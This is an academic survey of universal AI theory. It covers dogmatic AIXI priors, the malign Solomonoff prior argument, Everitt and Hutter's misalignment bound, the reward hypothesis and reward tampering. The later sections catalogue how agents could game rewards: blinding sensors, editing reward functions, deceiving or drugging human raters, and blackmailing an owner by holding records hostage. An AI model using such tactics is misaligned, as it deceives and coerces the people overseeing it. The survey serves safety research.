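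With a dogmatic prior, AIXI deviates from $\pi$ only if it expects almost no reward from following it. Leike and Hutter describe a task in which the agent earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 otherwise. A policy that gets only every third bit right has an average reward of 1/3. This is far above a threshold of 0.01, so a dogmatic AIXI keeps to the policy and does worse than random guessing. The prior doesn't have this effect if the agent cares only about the next reward, because the prospect of hell, where it would never earn reward again, then doesn't influence its choice. In his thesis, Leike extended the theorem to classes of environments that don't contain the mixture itself, by pairing each environment with a copy that punishes departures from $\pi$.

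The dogmatic prior also doesn't need a machine that differs much from an ordinary one. Running the ordinary machine's programs on the dogmatic machine takes at most $\lceil\log_2(1/\varepsilon)\rceil$ extra bits, which is 7 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Those 7 bits slightly raise the bound on a predictor's number of errors, but they can be enough to fix an agent's behaviour permanently.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

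The theorem undermines the claim in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is the upper bound of intelligence. The measure behind that claim, which Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007, gives a policy the score

$$\Upsilon_{\xi}(\pi)=\sum_{\nu}w(\nu)\,V^{\pi}_{\nu},$$

with each value taken at the start of the agent's life. AIXI has the highest score if the measure and the agent use the same machine. But if the agent has a suitable dogmatic prior and the measure doesn't, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum.

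One can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Suppose the measure gives nearly all its weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and every other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores almost 0, while any policy that starts with a different action scores almost 1. Even a policy that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the universal Turing machine that defines the measure is chosen suitably.

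AIXI is also Pareto optimal regardless of the weights, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so this property doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. For any policy, wherever another policy first acts differently, some computable environment rewards the original policy forever from that point and punishes the other.

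A natural choice of machine would solve much of this, but nobody has found one. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate one another, but found that the stationary distribution he needed does not exist. One could instead require short compilers to and from some agreed machine, but someone would still have to choose that machine. This requirement also may not exclude dogmatic priors. The compiler in one direction needs only the 7 bits above, and the other has to describe little more than the ordinary machine, $\varepsilon$ and $\pi$, so both could be short when $\pi$ is a simple policy such as "do nothing".

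*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a second prior over the reference machines. If this second prior covers all universal machines, the method yields the same class of priors as ordinary Solomonoff induction, so averaging over machines doesn't remove the arbitrariness. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) instead proposes that everyone agree on one machine that keeps the constants in the theorems small. This would make results comparable, but choosing a machine for its small constants gives no assurance about what an agent will believe about actions it never tries.

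### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Dogmatic priors do not harm prediction, and they arise only if someone picks a bad universal Turing machine. In a 2016 blog post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that universal priors may be dangerous even for prediction, and even if no one has rigged the machine. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) explains this argument most fully.

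*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a scenario in which designers want to know what a person in a sealed room will write after thinking for a year. They feed sensor data to a predictor that uses the universal prior, then act on its prediction. Christiano worries that programs with their own inhabitants may shape that prediction, though the argument needs several premises.

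- The prior counts the length of a program and ignores its running time. A program that simulates a whole universe from its beginning may be shorter than one that simulates a single person and a desk, because the universe's initial conditions may be easier to describe.
- Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent life evolves. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a few rules. Programs for it range from 6 to 96 bytes, depending on the language. Adding a starting pattern and a rule for reading off the output, Xu arrives at about 16 bytes, and he suggests 10 to 1,000 bytes for a universe with intelligent life.
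- Some of these beings care about other universes. They discover that a short program generates their own world, conclude that it has weight in universal priors, and see a way to influence whoever uses one.
- They can control their program's output. The program needs a rule that turns its universe into a string of bits, such as reading one cell at regular intervals. The beings guess which rules are simple and arrange matter so that those rules produce the bits they want.
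- They can work out where someone is using the prior to make an important decision. They reproduce the data that the decision maker has seen so far, and then output a prediction that serves their own ends.

Xu argues that a program that predicts well and later deceives need not be longer than one that only predicts well, because it doesn't have to contain the deception. It contains only the laws and starting conditions of a universe, and the inhabitants of that universe develop the plan to deceive.

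The conclusion also requires these programs to have substantial weight compared with honest ones. An honest program has to describe our universe and then locate one sensor in it, which may take many bits. The beings may save some of those bits by concentrating on the cases that matter to them. Xu guesses that between one in a billion and one in a million universes use a reference machine that favours the beings' world, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By ignoring all other cases, the beings can give these between $10^9$ and $10^{12}$ times as much weight, an advantage of about 30 to 40 bits.

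Until the decision, a manipulated program and an honest one predict the same data, so evidence doesn't change the odds between them. If their lengths differ by 10 bits, the shorter program has about a thousand times the weight of the longer one when the designers ask their question. The argument therefore depends on how the two lengths compare, which nobody has been able to calculate.

### Whether such beings could do it

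Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, examines this comparison most directly. He calls the decision makers' universe Predictoria and the manipulators' universe Adversaria. The universal prior doesn't assume that the predictor runs on a computer, so before any data arrive, the observations could just as well come from inside a star. A program that models Predictoria directly therefore needs bits to specify a robot or a brain as their source. A program that models Adversaria can leave out much of this specification, because Adversaria's inhabitants simulate only decision makers, but it has to describe Adversaria's physics. Wyeth doesn't know whether the physics takes more bits than the omitted specification.

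He lists further conditions. Adversaria must be simple and evolve life early, since specifying a very late time may take many bits. Its inhabitants must have a lot of computing power and a strong desire to influence other universes. Predictoria must be computable and preferably simple.

The manipulators' influence may also fade. Wyeth argues that each hypothesis must specify when they intervene, and that moments with short descriptions become rarer over time. After many such moments pass without incident, a predictor should eventually stop expecting an intervention. This process is slow, though, so fear of an intervention could affect decisions for many years. Wyeth is answering a comment by Wei Dai, who argued that a civilization could run a trillion simulations of our world and keep restarting them from the latest undisturbed state, so that their total weight never falls. Wyeth had previously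 rejected Christiano's argument outright. He now sees no obvious logical flaw in it, but guesses that the universal prior "probably isn't malign 'in practice'".

*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* gives a different reply, based on the output channel. The Turing machines that define the prior have work tapes, where the simulated beings would live, and a write-only output tape, so nothing on the work tapes can carry evidence about the output tape. Even if the beings knew everything else about their machine, they might face 80 unknown output instructions with three possibilities each. This gives $3^{80}$ combinations, or about 127 bits of uncertainty that intelligence cannot reduce. If they believe that they exist because their output has matched someone's data so far, interfering with their world could also end the simulation.

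Christiano replied in the discussion below that post. He agrees that the beings can't know the output rule, but says the same ignorance counts against the honest program, since only a tiny fraction of output rules read the data from one particular camera. A civilization that wants its message read could write it in star-sized clumps of matter, in extremely energetic collisions and in a quadrillion cameras, satisfying many rules at once. He concedes that the beings have one disadvantage, which is that they come late in a universe where much else is going on. His reply answers the claim that ignorance alone defeats the beings, but his view that they have an advantage over the honest program still rests on intuition about fractions that neither side can measure.

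*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024), by the blogger nostalgebraist, raises a computational problem with the argument. The universal prior is incomputable, so beings inside a computer program can't simulate anyone who uses it. They can simulate only people who use a computable substitute. A practical substitute would favour fast programs, and the beings' program would be very slow because it simulates billions of years of galaxies before its first useful output. The beings could therefore influence the universal prior, but they would have little influence on the faster substitutes whose use they can simulate. If a substitute did include the beings' own program, they would have to simulate themselves in order to simulate it. That simulation would always lag behind them, so they would reach each output only after they could no longer control it.

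One answer in the discussion compares the beings to an expert on a government panel, who can guess how officials decide whom to trust, and exploit it, without building a copy of the government. By this analogy, the beings need less than an exact simulation. Nostalgebraist responds that small approximation errors can completely change a self-referential system, as a thin layer of air near an aircraft's wing changes the forces on it, so an argument that ignores them may be wrong about the main result. The argument works only if the beings understand how the prior is used well enough to influence that use without being able to compute the prior, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

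Other contributors think the universal prior is incidental. Matolcsi (2024) holds in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that a more general argument can replace the part about Solomonoff induction. Vanessa Kosoy, in a review of Xu's post, names three ingredients: a preference for simple explanations, hypotheses that refer directly to the agent's own observations, and enough reasoning power to estimate what kinds of civilizations exist. An agent with all three might conclude, without running any universe in detail, that it is in a simulation. If Kosoy is right, the limits on computation give less protection than nostalgebraist suggests, but she leaves the formal analysis for later.

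### What either result means for a designer

Leike and Hutter proved that a dogmatic universal prior exists for every computable policy, but their theorem gives no estimate of how often an ordinary choice of machine would produce one. Christiano's claim would apply to ordinary machines, but it is a conjecture. Nobody has exhibited a manipulated program or proved a lower bound on the weight of such programs.

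The theorem shows that a prior can be unsafe even if it rules nothing out, because experience corrects only the beliefs that the agent's actions test. A designer therefore has to examine what the prior implies about actions the agent hasn't taken, and a bias of 7 bits is easy to overlook. Forced exploration, as in BayesExp, overcomes a dogmatic prior on any reference machine, but the agent then tests real traps along with imaginary ones.

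A designer could also try to use a dogmatic prior for safety, by making the agent believe that deviating from a certain policy leads to hell. But the theorem requires a computable policy that specifies an action for every history, and a designer who could write a good one would have little need for AIXI. The theorem also no longer guarantees that the agent will follow the policy once it expects a value of $\varepsilon$ or less from doing so.

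One option against malign hypotheses is to penalize running time. Because the universal prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, Schmidhuber (2002) proposed a speed prior, which favours data that a computer can generate quickly. Xu thinks this prior might reduce the weight of simulated civilizations, which need a long time to evolve before they can predict anything. Xu also reports Evan Hubinger's objection that a fast program may search for and run slower ones. Another option is to let precise historical data determine the reference machine, so that the simulated beings can't tell in advance which prior to target. This fails if they can simulate the history accurately or coordinate across universes.

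How the designer uses the predictions also matters. In the discussion below Wyeth's post, one commenter points out that the bound on total prediction error limits how often any program can mislead the predictor. Another replies that beings with goals inside a program can save its few false predictions for when they do the most damage, or make them about options that the decision maker is unlikely to choose and so will never check. A bound of a thousand errors is reassuring for a million routine forecasts if each mistake does little harm and is soon discovered, but much less so for the designers with the sealed room, who ask one important question and act on the answer before the year is over.

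## Goals defined over percepts and the meaning of misalignment

AIXI maximizes a sum of numbers that arrive in its percepts. Its designer usually wants something else, such as a clean room or a healthy patient. Learning doesn't remove this difference. An agent that explores enough and starts from a sensible prior may come to predict its percepts almost perfectly and still maximize the wrong thing.

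### Why the goal refers to percepts

An AIXI-type agent has only actions and percepts to work with, since its history and hypotheses concern nothing else. It is hard to define a goal over the internal states of the programs behind those hypotheses, because the universal prior covers all programs, and programs that predict the same percepts can work in entirely different ways. One program may simulate a room with furniture and dust, another may simulate the atoms in that room, and a third may only store a long list of camera images. The goal "no dust on the floor" describes a condition inside the first program, would need to be translated for the second, and corresponds to nothing in the third.

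de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, gives an example from physics. Suppose a programmer tells an agent that believes in classical physics to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and its goal no longer has a definite meaning. The set of possible percept sequences stays the same through any such change of theory, so a goal about percepts survives it. De Blanc notes that AIXI avoids the problem this way, but he finds the solution unsatisfactory, because builders care about changes in the world and reward is only a proxy for them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes defining the goal over the states of a model that the agent learns, though he concedes that this is impossible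 for a designer who knows nothing about the environment.

*From AGI to ASI* describes AIXI as initially uncertain about both the reward function and the workings of its environment. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares the rewards to bars on a screen that the agent wants to be as high as possible. She adds that the agent can't connect the bars to any pattern in the environment, which is slightly overstated. AIXI can learn which events make the bars rise, but its goal still refers only to the bars.

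### Comparing the designer's goal with the agent's

In *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) make the difference measurable by adding a single set of world states, which AIXI's hypotheses lack. (They have since marked the report as superseded by a 2019 paper on reward tampering.) The world passes through hidden states $s_0, s_1, s_2,\ldots$, as in a partially observable Markov decision process, and the agent learns about them only through its percepts.

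The designer, who may be a person, an organization or a country, has a true utility function $\dot u$ that assigns a number to every sequence of states. The agent has a utility function $\tilde u$ that assigns a number to every history $h$ of actions and percepts. For AIXI, $\tilde u$ is the discounted sum of rewards.

One can't subtract these functions directly, because they take different inputs. Everitt and Hutter therefore convert the true utility into a function of histories, by averaging it over all the state sequences that could lie behind a given history:

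$$\hat u(h)=\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[\,\dot u(s_0s_1s_2\ldots)\;\big|\;h\,\big].$$

Suppose a robot has to clean a room and sees it through a camera. The designer's true utility is 1 if the room is clean at the end of the day and 0 if it isn't. The agent's utility is 1 if the room looks clean and 0 otherwise. The robot does a quick tidy, after which the room always looks clean. With probability 0.7 it really is clean, and with probability 0.3 there is dirt under the rug. The robot's actions and percepts are the same in both cases, so both belong to the same history $h$. The agent's utility for that history is $\tilde u(h)=1$, while the converted true utility is

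$$\hat u(h)=0.7\times 1+0.3\times 0=0.7 .$$

The probabilities in this conversion come from the true environment $\mu$, not from the agent's beliefs. Neither the agent nor the designer knows $\mu$, so $\hat u$ is a tool for analysis that neither can compute.

The conversion also distinguishes a wrong goal from a lack of information. A robot that assigns this history a utility of 0.7 would count as perfectly aligned, even though it leaves dirt under the rug three days out of ten, because it values the history exactly as the designer would with the same evidence.

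### The bound on true value

Everitt and Hutter define misalignment as the expected gap between the two functions, over the histories that the agent's policy $\pi$ actually produces in $\mu$:

$$\text{misalignment}=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[\,|\tilde u(h)-\hat u(h)|\,\big].$$

They call the designer's expected utility $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\dot u]$ the true value of the agent. The agent's own expected utility, $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u]$, measures how well it achieves its own goal in the environment it is really in. Their main inequality connects the three quantities:

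$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\dot u]}_{\text{true value}}\;\ge\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u]}_{\text{agent's own expected utility}}-\;\underbrace{\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}\big[|\tilde u-\hat u|\big]}_{\text{misalignment}} .$$

The proof takes three steps.

1. The conversion leaves the average unchanged. For each history, $\hat u$ is the average of $\dot u$ over the possible states, so averaging $\hat u$ over all histories gives the overall average of $\dot u$. The true value therefore equals $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\hat u]$.
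2. Adding and subtracting $\tilde u$ gives $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\hat u]=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u]-\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u-\hat u]$.
3. A number is never larger than its absolute value, so $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[\tilde u-\hat u]$ is at most $\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\mu}[|\tilde u-\hat u|]$, which is the misalignment. Subtracting this larger quantity instead can only lower the right-hand side, and the inequality follows.

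For the quick tidy, the agent's expected utility is 1 and the misalignment is 0.3. The lower bound on the true value is therefore 0.7, and the true value equals it.

The bound is loose when the agent's utility understates how good some histories are. Suppose that under another policy the room looks clean half the time, with a converted true utility of 0.7, and looks dirty the other half, with a converted true utility of 0.3 because the "dirt" is sometimes a smudge on the lens. The agent's expected utility and the true value are both 0.5 because the two errors cancel. But misalignment averages the absolute values of the errors, so it is 0.3, and the bound guarantees a true value of only 0.2. In general, the true value exceeds the guaranteed minimum by twice the average amount by which $\hat u$ is above $\tilde u$. In an extreme case, an agent may be bad at achieving its own goal and still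 do a lot of good that isn't part of that goal.

### Putting both utilities on one scale

Multiplying a utility function by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the preferences it represents. If the agent's utility were ten times the designer's, the agent and designer would agree about every choice, but the formula would give a large gap. Everitt and Hutter therefore rescale both functions to have an average of 0 and an average square of 1.

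In the cleaning robot example, suppose the rescaling uses a reference policy under which the room looks clean half the time. A clean-looking room is really clean with probability 0.7, and a dirty-looking room never is. The agent's utility is then 1 or 0 with equal probability, and the converted true utility is 0.7 or 0 with equal probability. After rescaling, both are 1 or −1, so the misalignment disappears. This result is correct because if every clean-looking room carries the same risk of hidden dirt, a robot that maximizes clean-looking rooms makes the choices the designer would make. A conflict arises only if the robot can choose between ways of making the room look clean that carry different risks.

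The rescaling needs averages taken under a fixed reference policy, but the definition doesn't specify which one, and the size of the misalignment depends on the choice. The policy under assessment can't be used, because both expected utilities would then be 0 and the inequality would only imply that misalignment is never negative.

The rescaling also limits the misalignment of the reference policy. If $\rho$ is the correlation between the two utilities under that policy, the average squared gap is $1+1-2\rho$, so the misalignment is at most $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, or about 0.45 for a correlation of 0.9. But an agent that optimizes $\tilde u$ will usually follow a different policy, and a high correlation under the reference policy does not limit the gap under that one.

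### Weak and strong misaligned agents

According to Everitt and Hutter, most AI systems of their time had reward functions that would serve their designers poorly if optimized to the extreme. The systems were still useful because their intelligence was limited and people restricted what they could do. A highly intelligent system would come much closer to fully optimizing its own utility and would be harder to restrict, so its true value would probably fall rapidly as misalignment grew.

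The cleaning robot shows how this can happen. Suppose it can also clean carefully, which takes so long that it fails to finish on one day in ten. The room is clean on the other days, and its appearance always matches its condition. Careful cleaning therefore gives both the agent and the designer an expected utility of 0.9, on the original scale from 0 to 1. A weaker robot that can only clean carefully has no misalignment and a true value of 0.9. A more capable robot also discovers the quick tidy, which raises its own expected utility to 1, so it switches, and its true value drops to 0.7. The robot's goal hasn't changed, but its misalignment has risen from 0 to 0.3, because misalignment depends on the histories the agent brings about.

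The inequality alone doesn't imply this decline. It gives a minimum for the true value, and the same proof gives a maximum, which is the agent's own expected utility plus the misalignment. A large misalignment is therefore compatible with both good and bad outcomes. To predict a bad one, Everitt and Hutter need a further premise, which they take from Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The premise is that some plans score well on $\tilde u$ and badly on $\dot u$, and that a more capable search is more likely to find them. This is plausible when looking clean is easier than being clean, and more so if the agent can interfere with its own camera or reward. But it depends on which plans are possible in the agent's environment, which the mathematics doesn't establish.

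Everitt and Hutter also explain why a designer is unlikely to write a $\tilde u$ that matches $\dot u$. People don't fully know their own preferences, and they can't express everything they do know in a program. The reward function takes only the agent's actions and observations as input, and it may lack a good model for inferring the underlying states. The agent may also influence the reward process in ways the designer didn't intend. Better programming could reduce some of these problems, but even if the designer knows exactly what they want and makes no errors, the reward function still has limited information about the state.

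The analysis depends on how the situation is divided into time steps, actions and observations. Everitt and Hutter assume that the agent and the designer agree on this division, and they warn of subtle errors if the agent divides it differently. Rohin Shah, summarizing the report for the Alignment Newsletter, points out that the guarantees also depend on how one describes the agent's policy. For example, a person who wakes up refreshed thinks better than the night before, which could be described as a change to the person's policy or as one fixed policy that takes tiredness as an input.

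### Whether reward can express every goal

Choosing the right percept goal is a separate problem from whether a sum of rewards can express every goal that someone might want to give an agent. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as maximizing the expected total of a numerical signal that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates the hypothesis to 2004.

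Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They represent a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over finite histories, without any reference to a particular environment. Four conditions, known as the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, are necessary and sufficient for a utility function whose expected value matches these preferences:

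- Completeness: for any two options, one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: a preference for A over B stays the same if both are mixed with the same chance of C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Such a utility function $u$ is easy to turn into rewards if the rewards may depend on the whole history. The reward for each step is the change in utility over that step, $r=u(\text{history after the step})-u(\text{history before it})$. If the utility goes from 0 to 0.2 and then to 0.9, the rewards are 0.2 and 0.7, which add up to the final utility.

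Ordinary reinforcement learning requires more, because there the reward depends only on the latest step. Bowling and colleagues show that this is possible exactly when the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. It requires that putting the same step $t$ in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their utility by a factor $\gamma(t)$ between 0 and 1, which acts as a discount. The utility then has the form

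$$u(t\cdot h)=r(t)+\gamma(t)\,u(h),$$

where $t\cdot h$ is the history $h$ with the step $t$ in front of it.

A taste for variety violates this axiom. Suppose someone would rather eat fish one day and pasta the other, in either order, than the same meal twice. Preferring fish then pasta to fish twice requires $u(\text{pasta})>u(\text{fish})$, since the first day contributes the same $r$ and $\gamma$ to both sides. Preferring pasta then fish to pasta twice requires $u(\text{fish})>u(\text{pasta})$, which contradicts the first inequality. The problem disappears if the reward can depend on the previous day's meal.

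The fifth axiom is no obstacle for AIXI, because its environments may base the reward on the whole history. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* notes that results on the reward hypothesis typically rely on Markov assumptions that don't fit universal agents.

The other four axioms still exclude some goals. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that rewards can't represent goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. Someone may have no preference between a gain in justice and a gain in mercy without considering them equally good, but assigning each a single number either ranks one above the other or makes them equal. The paper recommends that designers recognize this restriction and stay open to other ways of describing goals, though it doesn't propose abandoning rewards.

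A strict limit on an average can also break the rules. Bowling and colleagues show this for agents that maximize one reward while keeping the expected total of another above some level. Suppose a taxi company wants the fastest service whose average safety margin isn't negative. Plan A has a speed of 1 and a margin of 0, and plan B has a speed of 2 and a margin of −1. The company chooses A because B isn't allowed. Now suppose it has to mix each plan half and half with plan C, which has a speed of 0 and a margin of 1. The mixture with A has a speed of 0.5 and a margin of 0.5, and the mixture with B has a speed of 1 and a margin of 0. Both are allowed and the second is faster, so the company's preference reverses, which violates independence.

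Bowling and colleagues extend their theorem to goals that belong to a designer instead of the agent. The designer has a separate stream of observations, possibly richer than the agent's, and sends rewards based on them. Bowling and colleagues call these goals objective, but they are still preferences about the designer's observations. If the designer can't see under the rug from the doorway either, a robot that hides dirt there earns the same reward as one that removes it. Even if the reward hypothesis is true of everything we mean by goals, the person giving the reward may not know what has happened.

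### AIXI with any continuous utility function

An agent's goal could be built in as a function of the history instead of being supplied through rewards. Heinisch suggested this for AIXI and noted that the sum of rewards is a special case. She considered her version safer but harder to build, because the designer has to specify the whole function in advance. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, made the idea rigorous in 2025. One motive was the concern that an agent maximizing external rewards may seek power at its creators' expense, whatever form the rewards take. A designer might therefore want to choose from a wider class of goals.

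In their version, the environment needs to produce only observations. A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each history, whether it is infinite or ends early, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest expected utility under AIXI's usual mixture. Knowledge-seeking agents are one special case.

Some utility functions have no optimal policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can press a button once. Pressing it at time $t$ gives an undiscounted payoff of $1-1/t$, and the agent receives no other payoff. Pressing at step 10 gives 0.9, and at step 100 gives 0.99. Waiting one more step before pressing always gives a higher payoff, but never pressing gives 0.

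To exclude such cases, they require $u$ to be continuous, in a sense unrelated to the continuity axiom. For any infinite history, the utilities of all histories that share its first $n$ steps must approach its own utility as $n$ grows, so events in the distant future make little difference. The utility function in the button example is not continuous, because a history in which the agent never presses has a utility of 0 but shares its first million steps with histories whose utility is almost 1. A discounted sum of bounded rewards is continuous, because the discount weight remaining after step $n$ shrinks to zero. Wyeth and Hutter state that an optimal policy exists for every continuous utility function.

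The generalized agent has its utility function from the start and has no reward signal to seize, whereas AIXI has to learn from experience what its environment rewards. This changes where the goal is located more than what it can express, since Bowling's construction already turns a utility over finite histories into history-dependent rewards. The utility function can also depend on the agent's actions, so a designer could give a low utility to any history in which the robot lifts the rug.

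But such a rule covers only what its author has thought of. Alex Mennen made this objection to Heinisch's proposal in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012). He argued that a utility function over histories still depends only on what the agent can observe, and that the agent would exploit any flaw in a rule against manipulating its input, so the rule would have to be perfect. A commenter below Heinisch's post asked how a machine with only sensory data could tell real utility from apparent utility. Wyeth doesn't claim to have solved this problem. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, he writes that any safety application would come much later, and that he doesn't expect writing a safe and useful utility function to be easy.

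After a quick tidy, the clean room and the room with dirt under the rug share one history, so every utility function over histories, continuous or not, still gives them the same value. The best value is 0.7, the converted true utility. A function that gave every history its converted true utility would have no misalignment, but to write it, the designer would have to know how often a quick tidy leaves hidden dirt, and the corresponding frequencies for every other course of action. Those frequencies are part of $\mu$, the environment that the agent was built to discover.

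## Ways to obtain reward without doing the task

A cleaning robot could earn full reward by hiding dirt under a rug, which leaves its camera, reward function and reward signal as the designer built them. It could also earn full reward by covering the camera, editing the reward function, or writing a higher number where the computer stores the reward. Everitt and Hutter propose a systematic way to look for such shortcuts.

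The designer first draws a causal graph of everything the agent's actions could influence, with arrows leading from causes to effects. The designer then asks whether each signal or state of the world in the graph can mislead, and whether the agent or anything else could change it improperly. For each function, the designer asks whether its author could have specified it wrongly, whether something could fool it, and whether the agent or anything else could modify it.

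### A reward function written in advance

The simplest case is a preprogrammed reward function, which the designer finishes before the agent starts and which nobody corrects afterwards. (A function learned from human demonstrations also counts if the learning has ended.) In this setup the function sees the same observations as the agent, and the intended route from action to reward is

$$a_t\;\to\;s_t\;\to\;o_t\;\xrightarrow{\;R_t\;}\;r_t .$$

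The action $a_t$ changes the state of the world $s_t$, sensors turn that state into an observation $o_t$, and the reward function $R_t$ turns the observation into a reward $r_t$. But the agent's actions may also affect $o_t$, $R_t$ or $r_t$ directly, and each of these direct effects is a possible way to obtain reward without doing the task.

An observation can mislead even if the sensor works perfectly. A vacuum cleaner that earns reward for seeing no dirt can point its sensors at the clean parts of the room. A factory robot might put up coloured tape in a pattern that makes the reward function classify the task as finished. An agent can also disable its sensors. For example, a surveillance agent whose reward rises when it sees less crime can short-circuit its cameras.

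The line between using a sensor normally and tampering with it isn't obvious, since a robot changes its view whenever it turns its head. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021), which replaced the 2018 report, defines tampering as pushing the relation between the observation and the task-relevant features of the world outside the range that the designer intended. Putting a picture of a clean floor in front of the lens therefore counts as tampering, even though the camera still accurately shows what is in front of it.

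The reward function may be wrong from the start, in which case an agent can exploit it without altering it. This has happened with real agents. In the video game CoastRunners, an agent meant to win a boat race earned more points by driving in a small circle, repeatedly collecting the same targets and crashing into other boats. In RoadRunner, another agent got itself killed at the end of the first level to avoid the harder second level.

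An agent that receives wireless software updates could change its reward function by designing an update that makes the function always return the maximum. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code through a particular sequence of moves, so a capable agent might rewrite its score by playing the game. Such a change may have a lasting effect, whereas corrupting the reward signal affects only the current step.

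Everitt and Hutter illustrate the last link, the reward signal, with an imagined program that looks after a computer system. While inspecting a suspicious process, the program finds a variable that correlates almost perfectly with its own reward. It finds that changing this variable can raise its reward far beyond the normal range, and then begins to encrypt the system with its own secret key so that nothing can lower the reward again.

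*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) models this kind of interference as $r=d_s(\check r)$, where $\check r$ is the reward before interference and $r$ is the reward the agent receives. The function $d_s$ is part of the state of the world, so the agent's actions can change it. Normally $d_s$ passes the reward on unchanged. If the agent makes its reward sensor always report 1, $d_s$ returns 1 for every input, and the reward no longer gives any information about the agent's work.

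The term wireheading comes from experiments in the 1950s in which researchers put electrodes into the pleasure centres of rats' brains. The rats became so addicted to pressing the button that activated the electrodes that they forgot to eat and sleep. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of reward hacking, which is the exploitation of any flaw in the reward. The boat's behaviour in CoastRunners can be addressed with a better reward function, but an agent that can edit its reward needs a design that keeps the reward out of its control.

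According to Everitt and Hutter, none of these shortcuts is much less harmful than the others, because each almost eliminates the agent's incentive to serve the designer. Securing one link therefore achieves little if the agent can still exploit another.

### A person who gives the reward

A designer can avoid writing a reward function by having a person watch the agent and press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which gives a reward of 1 or 0. The intended sequence is that the agent's action affects the state of the world, the person observes and judges the result, and that judgement determines the reward. This removes the two hardest problems of the preprogrammed setup. The designer can no longer misstate the person's values in code, and the agent gains nothing by blinding its own camera, because the reward no longer depends on what that camera shows.

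When a person gives the reward, an agent can deceive or manipulate that person. One real agent, whose task was to grasp an object, placed its hand so that it looked to a non-expert as if it were holding the object. A more capable agent might insert stories about its achievements into the person's news feed. It might also alter the person's judgement, either with a drug that makes people happy and likely to approve of anything, or by planting false memories that the agent did something very good and has not yet been rewarded for it. The agent can also trigger the reward signal itself. For example, a robot with the reward button on its head can press it by banging its head against a wall.

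In another of Everitt and Hutter's scenarios, a household robot can't interfere with the reward signal because the remote control works only with the owner's fingerprint and the reward travels over a secure, encrypted channel. Instead, the robot takes the owner's vinyl records hostage and threatens to break one whenever the reward is below the maximum. It also breaks records if anyone comes too close or if its charging outlet loses power. The owner sees the situation accurately and nobody has altered their judgement, but they press thumbs-up to save the records. Everitt and Hutter conclude that people are misspecified as reward functions for their own utility, because under threat they may give high rewards for outcomes they dislike.

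Some may argue that deceiving a person is harmless if it makes them happy. Everitt and Hutter reply that many people disagree, and refer to the philosopher Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that would give its user any experience they wanted, though none of it would be real.

They consider the results for this setup mostly negative, and the comparison seems even less favourable when it includes who is harmed. An agent that short-circuits its own camera ruins some equipment and leaves its task undone, whereas threats, drugs and lies directly harm the person the agent was built to serve. A designer can also test a reward function on many inputs before the agent starts, but can't test a supervisor's response to blackmail in the same way.

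### Why any history with maximal reward is optimal

All these examples follow from one short result. A reward maximizer with discount factor $\gamma$ and rewards between 0 and 1 assigns a history the utility

$$\tilde u=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_k\;\le\;\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\gamma^k .$$

A history with a reward of 1 at every step is optimal for the agent because it reaches the upper limit on the sum of rewards, and the sum doesn't depend on how the rewards came about. Everitt and Hutter state this for both setups. The history is optimal even if the agent has corrupted its observations, its reward function, its reward signal, the person who gives the reward, or any combination of these. It is also optimal if the original reward function, or the person before being corrupted, would have punished the corruption.

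The result doesn't imply that a reward maximizer prefers tampering. A history in which honest work earns a reward of 1 at every step is equally good, and an agent whose reward function already gives the maximum in every state has no reason to change it. Tampering becomes attractive if honest work earns less than the maximum and the agent wouldn't lose too much reward in the attempt.

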